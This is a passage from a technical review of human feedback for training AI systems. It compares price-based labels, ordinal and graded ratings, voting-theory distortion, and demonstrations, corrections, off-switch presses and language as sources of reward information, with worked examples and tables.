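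The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These add up to more than 100% because a method also counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. The failure described by the theorem therefore does occur, although plain choices usually gave the right answer.

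Whitfill and Slocum also fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters. With simulated labels, training on prices produced 50% more reward than DPO. That test was favourable to prices, because the labels were the exact differences in the reward that the researchers later used for scoring. The results with the human labels were more modest:

| Measure | Plain choices | Prices |
|---|---|---|
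| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices hardly changed how often the model was right overall, but the model was right more often where labellers cared most and did worse on style.

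Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they cluster more tightly than the model's logistic curve. This seems mistaken, because the curve describes how choices vary when the same two options come up repeatedly, not how prices vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Can people give meaningful numbers?

Developers have mostly avoided cardinal feedback because they expect it to be noisy, tiring to give and inconsistent between people. Whitfill and Slocum reply that their labellers still judge one response relative to another, and that money is a familiar scale. A five-point rating lacks this advantage, since a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. On new pairs, the method trained on prices predicted the stated price with 56% less error than DPO did. A method trained on prices should predict them better, but it couldn't if the prices were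 pure noise.

The labellers never actually paid, so they may have exaggerated their prices. If someone doubles every price, their favourite model stays the same, but uneven exaggeration does harm, for example if people overstate what they would pay for responses that make them look virtuous.

Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is harder. Suppose one labeller prices three improvements at $1, $2 and $3, and another at $10, $20 and $30. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which makes the two sets identical. This is right if the second labeller is merely richer but wrong if they care ten times as much, and we can't tell which from the prices. Whitfill and Slocum say they want to serve only the developer's preference, so they don't need to weigh one person against another. That is reasonable for a company with a specific product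 in mind, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to serve a varied public.

People may also not have such numbers in their heads. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, thinks that software agents bargaining over money could calculate their utilities, but doubts that human voters can put a number on how far they are from a politician's views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that people often answer without holding a genuine opinion, or make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. If so, plain comparisons are unreliable too, and their simplicity makes the problem harder to see.

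### What a majority leaves out

Long before chatbots, voting theorists studied the loss from ordinal reports, which rank options without showing how strongly people prefer them. They measure this loss by distortion, which is the total value of the best option divided by the total value of the chosen option, in the worst case that fits the reports. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey, opens with an example that also applies to 100 neighbours who share a cleaning robot. Fifty of them very slightly prefer a morning run to an evening run and value each at about 0.5. The other fifty value an evening run at 1 and a morning run at 0. The vote is tied, and if the morning wins, the neighbours get a total value of 25 instead of 75, so the distortion is 3.

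The distortion can get much worse with more options. Suppose there are m options and each person's values are scaled to add up to 1. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) call this scaling a "one voter, one vote" principle, because it stops anyone from gaining influence by reporting enormous values. If the winner is the option that the most people name as their favourite, at least 1/m of voters named it, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its average value is at least 1/m². The best option's average value can't exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that picks a winner without using chance can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if everyone submits a full ranking.

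Mandal and colleagues asked how far the distortion could fall if voters sent a different kind of message. With 1,024 options, and ignoring constant factors, their results give:

| What each voter sends | Bits | Distortion without chance |
|---|---|---|
| Their favourite | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Their favourite, and whether its value is above 1/32 | 11 | 33,000 |
| A full ranking | 8,769 | 1,000,000 |
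| A rough value for every option, on 11 levels | 3,542 | A constant |

One bit about preference strength improves the guarantee more than the other 8,759 bits of the ranking do. The rough values also take fewer than half as many bits as the ranking, because a voter can put many options on the same level instead of sorting them. Choosing the winner partly at random lowers the figure for rankings to about √m, or 32, which is still worse than a constant.

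*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, 2020) derives how many bits each voter must send to keep the distortion down to d. With m options, and ignoring logarithmic factors, each voter must send about m/d bits if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if the organiser draws the question at random. For 1,024 options and d = 4, these come to 256 bits and 16 bits.

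Both figures assume that every voter answers the same question in the same way. Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia had already shown in 2011 that about log₂ m bits per voter are enough if voters may follow different rules. In one version, each voter chooses an option with a probability equal to its value to them, so the expected number of votes for an option equals its total value to all voters. This method applies random rounding to a crowd, and it requires voters to know their own values and randomize honestly.

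Voters can also supplement a ranking with a few numerical values. Anshelevich and colleagues report that asking each voter for the value of one well-chosen option reduces the distortion from about m² to about m.

### How many people must speak?

The worst cases above allow values to be almost arbitrary. Another branch of the theory treats voters and options as points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and assumes that people prefer options closer to them. Distortion is then the voters' total distance from the winner divided by their total distance from the best option. Rankings do much better under this assumption, and can guarantee a distortion of at most 3 however many options there are.

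Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, proved a lower limit on the total communication in this setting. With n voters, any procedure that doesn't use chance and guarantees a distortion of at most α, where α is 3 or more, needs at least

2n / (α + 1)

bits in the worst case, even with only two options and unlimited rounds of questions. Suppose that 1,000 people must choose between two options two units apart, and that the first option wins after only 200 people have sent a message. Those 200 might stand almost exactly halfway between the options, while the other 800 stand right next to the loser. The winner then costs 200 × 1 + 800 × 2 = 1,800, the loser would have cost 200, and the distortion is 9. To guarantee 3, at least 500 people must send a bit. Agreeing that silence means a vote for one side doesn't help, because in the worst case the voters whose answers matter are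 the ones who have to speak.

Random selection removes this limit. Kempe notes that picking one voter at random and adopting their favourite gives an expected distortion below 3, and only that voter has to send anything. However, few organisations would accept this procedure for an important decision. Kempe also proved that without randomness, if each voter sends b bits in a single round using the same code, the distortion for m options is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, which is about 203 for 1,024 options and 10 bits. More rounds reduce the distortion a lot. Chen and colleagues designed a procedure that guarantees a distortion of at most 5 in three rounds, because after the first round each voter only has to rank a short list.

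### One chatbot for everyone

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function, as if one person had made all the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated what this can cost. In their model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The noise helps, because the best guarantee no longer worsens as the number of options grows. But if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

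(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited data. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

An example with 1,000 people shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 187 people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 813 value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When A is compared with any other response, the 187 choose it 99% of the time and the 813 choose it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. Since every pair splits evenly, no method can identify A from the comparisons. Yet A's total value is 187, about 2.3 times the total of roughly 81 for each other response.

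The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts their choices only about four times as far from 50%. Noisy choices therefore reflect some of the difference in strength, but the choice curve reduces it. With many labelled answers from each person, a developer could solve the problem by estimating everyone's values separately.

One method achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. It therefore wins at least half its comparisons with the mixture that has the highest average value, W*. Let W be its own average value. For any two responses that a person values at u and v,

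P(first over second) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv)

where ℓ is the slope of the straight line that joins the ends of the choice curve, about 0.107 when β is 4.6. Averaging over people and responses gives 0 ≤ W/4 − ℓW*, so W*/W is at most 1/(4ℓ), or 2.34 again.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. When training can change the chatbot without limit, their worst-case distortion is between about β and β² for large β. In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to its original version, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

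Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses. Suppose that 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while 5% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. C is clearly best, but the original chatbot almost never produces it, so training can only choose between A and B. A is worth 0.21 on average and B 0.05, and people choose A over B 70% of the time. However, if nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, the fitted rewards depend mainly on how often A and B beat C, which is 5.1% of the time for A and 5.9% for B. RLHF therefore picks B, even though its average value is about a quarter of A's.

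These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turned 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison per person, then measured how well the results served six overlapping groups. Even with the noise set to zero, where the theory gives no guarantee, Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 for whichever group fared worst.

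But serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Learning from everyone's comparisons had raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than no learning would have. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the figure to 1.08 with a method that uses group membership, such as age or coffee expertise, to decide who gets which coffee. They prove that the method matches the best possible guarantee for every listed group at once, and that a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite that the method is free to serve. Each person still makes only one comparison, and the extra information comes from knowing which groups that person belongs to.

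## Does a finer rating scale train a better system?

A designer who wants more information from each person than a single comparison provides could ask for a rating instead, on a scale of 5, 10 or even 100 points. A 100-point rating could in principle carry log₂ 100, or 6.64, bits, but people can't supply nearly that much, and common training methods discard some of what they do supply.

### How many grades can people tell apart?

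George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which people identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. Listeners who gave each tone a number almost never confused two or three pitches, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenters used, the answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits, the equivalent of identifying six tones without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

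People did better when the stimuli differed in several ways at once. Tones that varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration, conveyed 7.2 bits. A designer may therefore learn more by asking about noise, speed and cleanliness separately than by adding points to a single scale.

Opinions have no correct answer, so researchers often check whether people give the same rating twice. In 2000, the psychologists Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two to four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity, and the results improved up to about seven points. With more than ten points, people's ratings tended to be less consistent from one occasion to the next.

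A small calculation shows why adding more grades to a scale stops helping. Suppose an owner's considered opinion of a cleaning run is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but their impression on the day is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The owner reports the grade that contains their impression, or the nearest end grade if the impression falls outside the scale.

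| Equal grades on the scale | Bits per rating without errors | Bits per rating with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 2.41 |

With 100 grades, the ratings have an entropy of 6.60 bits, but 4.19 of those bits come from the errors. Going from 2 grades to 5 doubles the information, while going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.32 bits. The extra grades do no harm in this calculation, but they could in practice if they slow people down or if a training method fits the errors as if they were preferences.

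### When raters use only the ends

People may also ignore most of the grades on a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to ask good questions about research papers. In a pilot, they rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, so they switched to yes-or-no scores.

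If 85% of ratings are at the extremes, a five-point rating has an entropy of at most 1.70 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five grades are used equally. That maximum is still above the one bit a yes-or-no score can carry, and the other 15% of ratings may include doubtful cases that a yes-or-no score hides. The pilot gave Sharma and colleagues a reason to choose yes-or-no scores, but they did not test that choice by training models on both kinds of score. The pattern probably also depends on what was being rated. Whether a question cites specific content from a paper is close to a yes-or-no matter, whereas people answering opinion surveys often avoid the ends of the scale.

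### Making the same ratings coarser

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses on several qualities, including toxicity, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then made two coarser versions of the toxicity ratings. One merged the grades into disagree, neutral and agree, and the other also dropped the neutral ratings. They trained seven language models on each version with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of responses, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

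All three versions reduced toxicity, and the one with the finest scale reduced it most. When two ratings differ, they show which response is better. The last column below is a separate calculation of how many pairs of ratings would differ if people chose all five grades equally often.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Pairs that show a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 | 80% |
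| Three points | −0.225 | 64% |
| Two points, without neutral ratings | −0.198 | 32% |

The last column matters because DPO uses only the order of the two ratings. It treats a pair rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 1 and 2. The extra grades can therefore help only by breaking ties, which gives the model more pairs to learn from. The improvement may come from this additional data rather than from information about how toxic each response was.

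The five-point version beats the two-point version by 0.044 (p = 0.0141) and the three-point version by only 0.017 (p = 0.0140). These nearly equal p-values are puzzling, because both can be right only if the smaller gap was measured about 2.6 times as precisely. The paper also calls the smaller gap marginal, which would fit a p-value of 0.14 better. The advantage over the two-point version is better supported.

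Even that result doesn't show that designers should stop asking yes-or-no questions, because nobody in the study answered one. People who chose "neutral" would have had to decide yes or no, and their decisions might have been informative. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may not preserve their meaning, and recommend collecting ratings separately on each scale. The toxicity scores were also only roughly checked. Two experts compared them with their own judgements on 50 responses and agreed 85% of the time.

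How disagreements between raters were handled made a bigger difference than the number of grades. People gave different ratings to the same response about 85% of the time. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242. The reduction was 0.229 when the ratings for each response were averaged, 0.158 when the majority's rating was used, and only 0.039 when training was limited to unanimous cases. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, so the amount of data can't explain why averaging did better. The average presumably keeps some of the information in the disagreement.

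The training method mattered too. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that used the five grades as numerical rewards, reduced it by only 0.020.

### Learning who is a harsh rater

When several people rate the same thing, fine ratings can also reveal each person's rating habits. Suppose someone usually gives −4 on a scale from −5 to +5, but gives one item −1. A two-point scale would record both ratings as negative, but the finer scale shows that −1 is unusually high for this person, which suggests that other people will like the item.

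Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested whether a computer can exploit such habits. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, all answered on the 11-point scale. They then merged the answers into five grades and into two, assigning neutral answers to either side at random.

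They used answers from up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the distribution of the answers and pulled it towards the usual distribution across questions. The other was a neural network whose input included who had given each answer. For each scale, they calculated how many people's answers the network needed in order to predict as well as the averaging method.

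| Grades | Fewer people needed with the network | People needed to match 18 averaged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hardly any | About 17 |
| 5 | 44% | About 10 |
| 11 | 54% | About 8 |

Averaging discards some of the information in a fine rating. It estimates the share of the population that would answer 2 or lower by counting the raters who did, so a −5 and a +1 count equally. The network can use the difference between them because it has learned what each person's −5 usually means. With only two grades, the network has almost no extra information to use.

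The table compares the two methods on the same scale, so it doesn't show that 11 grades describe a population better than five. The network also can't learn people's habits unless they answer enough questions. The toxicity study would have given it little data, since each person rated five responses.

The reduction shrinks further once the ratings needed to train the network are counted. Kagrecha and colleagues repeated the test with measures closer to those used for training chatbots, and the network needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale. In their example, 10,000 items with 20 ratings each require 200,000 ratings. The network would need 14 ratings per item, plus 20 for each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000. That is a useful 20% reduction, but they did not train a chatbot with fewer ratings to confirm that it would be equally good.

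### From "significantly better" to a reward

Developers often ask people how much better one response is than another, but Kagrecha and colleagues note that several well-known training projects then reduced the answer to a plain preference or a tie. Having labellers put a price on improvements is one way to keep the strength of a preference. Keeping the original grades is simpler, but a designer then has to assign a number to a grade such as "slightly better".

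*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common shortcuts, which all start from the Bradley-Terry model and use the gap s between the two responses' rewards.

- A margin asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger. Meta's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better" when they trained Llama 2.
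- Scaling gives strong preferences more weight in training, for example three times as much as slight ones.
- Soft labels treat each grade as a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

The designer has to guess all these numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn them from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that thresholds divide the possible gaps into ranges, one for each grade, and that people apply them with some noise. With thresholds ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ for the three positive grades,

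P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − s) − σ(ζ₁ − s)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The formula for "better" uses ζ₃ and ζ₂, and "significantly better" takes all the probability above ζ₃. In the symmetric version, the negative grades use the same thresholds with a minus sign. Training looks for the rewards and thresholds that make the recorded grades most probable.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The model then gives these probabilities for a small gap and a large one:

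| Label | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Better | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| About equal | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Worse, to any degree | 0.27 | 0.08 |

"Significantly better" is about 3.5 times as likely with the large gap as with the small one, so it is good evidence that the gap is large. "Slightly better" is a little more likely with the small gap. If the person could only say "better", that answer would be 1.6 times as likely with the large gap, whichever label they would have chosen. That is too weak when they would have said "significantly better", and it points to the wrong gap when they would have said "slightly better".

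The methods also differ in how hard they push a model to widen a gap during training. If the gap is currently 1, the push is as follows:

| Method | Label "significantly better" | Label "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaling | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.88 | 0 |

For the top grade, ordinal regression is the same as the margin method, except that it learns the margin. On lower grades, the margin method always pushes the gap between the two responses' scores wider, even when the label is "slightly better", while ordinal regression starts to narrow the gap once it is too wide for the label.

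When a model learns the thresholds and already fits every label, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by a number above one improves the fit further, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds.

They trained three language models on two public datasets whose labels have seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The table shows the average scores on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better response.

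| Training data and base model | Best of the three shortcuts | Symmetric ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 (margin) | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.800 (scaling) | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.807 (soft label) | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.805 (soft label) | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.756 (scaling) | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.730 (scaling) | 0.764 |

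Ordinal regression beat all three shortcuts in only half of these cases, and in four of six on a second benchmark. Averaged over both benchmarks, it did about two points better than margins or scaling and four points better than soft labels. The improvement is modest, but ordinal regression is a sensible default because the best shortcut changed from case to case and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

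All four methods used the grades, so comparing them doesn't show whether the grades themselves helped. In one direct comparison, a model trained on plain preferences made 433 errors on RewardBench, while one trained with ordinal regression made 282. This is encouraging, but it involved only one base model and one dataset. The average error, measured by how much more reward the worse response received, was also 87% smaller. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model that gives smaller rewards to everything also makes smaller errors, and the penalty on thresholds tends to keep rewards small.

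The model recovered the strength of people's preferences only roughly. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model did worse, predicting the exact grade at most 16% of the time. In another test, moving every label by one grade changed the RewardBench score little, from 0.843 to between 0.808 and 0.846. The method is therefore robust to raters who are consistently too generous or too strict. The result may also mean that the exact grade contributes little to performance on this benchmark.

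### Scores from a program

A program can measure some kinds of success to any number of decimal places. Experiments with such scores show how the fineness of a scale affects training, but they can't show how many grades a person can use.

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, trained models to click on the right part of a computer screen. Their first reward fell continuously with the distance between the click and the target. It gave the model too weak a signal to learn well. A simple reward of +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss was more stable, but it treated near misses and wild misses alike. They settled on six levels, which they report worked best:

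| Where the click landed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Far outside the target | −1 |
| Some way outside | −0.5 |
| Just outside | −0.1 |
| Inside, near the edge | +0.1 |
| Further inside | +0.5 |
| Near the centre | +1 |

The continuous reward had a finer scale, but it barely distinguished near misses from hits. If the target is a button in the corner of a 1920 × 1080 screen, the largest possible miss is about 2,200 pixels, so a click that misses by 22 pixels earns 0.99, compared with 1 for a hit. Almost the whole scale covers larger misses, which a trained model rarely makes. About half of the models' remaining errors on the training set were near misses. A hit also earned 1 wherever it landed on the target, so the reward did not favour clicks near the centre.

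How much a small difference in reward matters also depends on how the training method compares attempts. Feizi and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each click and compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. If four attempts hit the button and four miss by 22 pixels, the continuous reward gives each hit an advantage of about 0.006, while the simple reward gives it 1.14, or 200 times as much. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards within the group, so the two rewards would produce the same advantages here, because each has only two values in this group.

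Yes-or-no scores have a different weakness. If all eight attempts get the same score, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing. All eight fail 43% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 92% of the time when the chance is 1%. Finer scores can break these ties by giving partial credit.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that partial credit can also reward failure. Suppose a program scores wrong answers −2 or −1 and right answers 1 or 2, and four attempts at a hard problem get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the last attempt is 0.75 above average, and GRPO will make that wrong answer more likely. With yes-or-no scores, all four attempts would have tied and the model would not have changed.

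Their remedy is never to let the comparison point fall below the lowest score that counts as correct:

baseline = max(lowest acceptable score, group average)

If the lowest acceptable score is 1, the four attempts get −3, −3, −3 and −2, so training discourages all of them and the worst ones most. Once the average score rises above 1, the method works like GRPO again, and training favors better correct answers over merely adequate ones. Garg and colleagues used both methods to train models that judge solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Models trained on programming with the new method did better on mathematics than those trained with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics with it did better on programming. So graded scores can be useful, but the training method has to distinguish failing grades from passing ones.

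Noise is the other danger, especially when a language model gives the marks out of 10. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge happens to give one of them an 8 and the rest a 7. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer marked 8 has an advantage of 2.65, the same as one correct answer would have among seven wrong ones. A judge that only marked answers right or wrong would probably have passed all eight, and the model would have learned nothing from the chance difference.

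Experiments comparing coarse and fine scales can therefore easily disagree. Finer scores should help when tasks are hard, most attempts fail and the judge can reliably distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They should help less, or do harm, when most attempts are about equally good and the judge's scores vary by chance. A designer can check for this variation before training by having the judge score the same answers several times. If an answer that gets a 7 often gets an 8 when scored again, the designer should probably merge those two grades.

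## How do signals compare with demonstrations, corrections and language?

Instead of rating a robot with a button press, a person can show it what to do, push it onto another path, switch it off or tell it what they want. Comparing these methods with button presses requires a common measure, which the noisy-choice model of Jeon and colleagues provides by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options.

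### Four kinds of feedback on one small grid

For each kind of feedback, the designer has to specify the set C of options that the person chose from and a grounding ψ, a rule that links each option to robot behaviour. The noisy-choice formula then applies as before, with r(ψ(c); θ) as the reward for option c and β as the person's reliability. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and a press on an off switch isn't robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues link a press to what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and not pressing to the path the robot was about to take. The robot therefore learns from a press that its plan was worse than standing still, which should change its later plans too.

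Put the cleaning robot in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid. Its owner wants it to finish in one of the four corners, and the robot considers each corner equally likely, so it lacks two bits. The reward is minus the number of steps between the square where it stops and the right corner, with no diagonal steps. The owner can give feedback in four ways:

- Demonstration: the owner steers the robot to any of the nine squares.
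- Comparison: the robot proposes two squares and the owner picks one.
- Correction: the robot arrives in the top-left corner, and the owner leaves it there, pushes it one square right or pushes it one square down.
- Off switch: the robot is about to leave for the top-left corner, and the owner lets it go or keeps it in the middle.

The table gives the mutual information between the owner's choice and the right corner. For each value of β, the comparison uses the most informative pair of squares.

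| Feedback | Bits, no mistakes | Bits, β = 1 | Bits, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.038 |
| Comparison | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.053 |
| Correction | 1.31 | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| Off switch | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.014 |

A correction has three options, so it could carry up to 1.58 bits, but an owner who wants the bottom-right corner gains equally from either push, so the robot can't always tell from a push which corner the owner wants. The off switch could carry one bit but conveys only half a bit, because an owner who wants the top-right or bottom-left corner has no reason to prefer either option. The robot ends up two steps from that corner whether it moves or not.

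In practice, an off switch usually conveys much less per run. If people need to stop a robot once in 100 runs, the switch conveys an average of 0.08 bits per run. The rare press can still be very informative. If only one of 100 equally likely reward functions would lead people to press the switch, a press identifies that function.

Jeon and colleagues add that the choice of feedback type is informative. Suppose the owner can either switch the robot off at the start or push it at the end. An owner who wants the top-right corner will now wait and push right, so only someone who wants the bottom-right corner will use the switch. Pressing the switch previously left three corners possible but now identifies one, and the owner's choice conveys the full two bits.

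Language also fits the scheme, with an instruction standing for all the behaviour consistent with it. "Go to the top", for example, stands for any of the three top squares. An owner who can say only "top", "bottom", "left" or "right" can convey one bit, while one who can name the corners conveys two. The robot should also consider what the person could have said instead. Standing still is consistent with "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

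### How reliable is the person?

When β is 0.2, the comparison reveals more than the demonstration. A careless owner often steers the robot to the middle square, which reveals nothing, but the robot can ask the owner to choose between opposite corners, where the choice matters most. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same reversal in larger simulated grids.

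A common rule of thumb is to start with demonstrations and then use comparisons. This order worked best in an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, in which a robot chose its own questions. Demonstrations quickly ruled out most reward functions, and comparisons then refined the robot's estimate. But the simulated person in the experiment never made mistakes. With an unreliable person, comparisons may be the better choice from the start.

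A robot that overestimates the person's reliability also learns the wrong thing from mistakes. Suppose the owner wants the top-right corner but steers into the top-left one by accident. The robot initially gave the right corner a probability of 0.25. Afterwards, that probability depends on the β it assumes:

| β the robot assumes | Belief in the right corner after the slip |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 |
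| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.002 |

If the owner steers correctly, the robot ranks the right corner first at every β above zero. Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of both results and recommend erring towards a low β. But in the paperclip game, assuming too little reliability was the only harmful error. An underestimate can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one of their simulations, comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, and a robot that assumed β = 1 for both did not take advantage of the difference.

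The researchers also estimated β from data. Seven people gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions, using slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, but helped a great deal when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The sample was tiny, and the method requires people to pretend to have preferences that the designer already knows. In simulations, a single fitted β partly compensated for short-sightedness, but not for excessive optimism.

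### What else could the person have done?

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

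In the worst cases, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose the owner wants the bottom-right corner, but a faulty remote control can reach only the top-left corner and the top-middle square. The owner chooses the top-middle square because it is one step closer to the goal. The robot believes the owner could have chosen the top-middle square, the right-middle square or the bottom-right corner. The owner's choice is the furthest of these from their goal. A robot that expects no mistakes gives the top-left corner a probability of 2/3, the top-right corner 1/3, and the owner's real goal zero.

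If the robot had added the top-left corner to its list, it would have settled on the top-right corner instead, which is still wrong but two steps from the goal rather than four. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, because the worst error can happen only if every option on the list is at least as good as the one the person chose.

They tested five kinds of mismatch in simulated grids with patches of lava, with 24 trials of each. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind. The mean loss was highest, at 2.06, when each list contained options missing from the other and only the robot's list included the best option. The largest loss in those trials was 24.7. The other four kinds had mean losses between −0.04 and 0.23.

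A negative loss means that the mistake helped. If the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Real people's blind spots are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. In another test, a small misunderstanding caused a loss of 0.67. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had rejected a lava-free route that never reached it.

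Comparisons avoid most of this risk because the robot chooses the two options and shows them to the person. With demonstrations, the robot has to guess what the person was able to do and which options they thought of.

### Training on six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions. For each of ten tasks, which included simulated walking, driving and moving an object with a robot arm, a program generated 10,000 items of each kind. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward.

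No kind of feedback was best on every task. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task, and other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions also continued to do well when the researchers added errors to the feedback. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind on one running task but was no better than the average single kind on a walking task.

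The way descriptions were produced helps explain their success. The program calculated each one by averaging the true reward over a group, so it gave the learner a number, while a comparison gave it at most one bit. People don't have such numbers available, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from them. Comparing 10,000 of each kind of feedback also ignores effort, since demonstrating 50 steps of walking presumably takes a person longer than rating them. The experiment shows that comparisons have no built-in advantage when feedback is plentiful, but it can't show which kind people should give.

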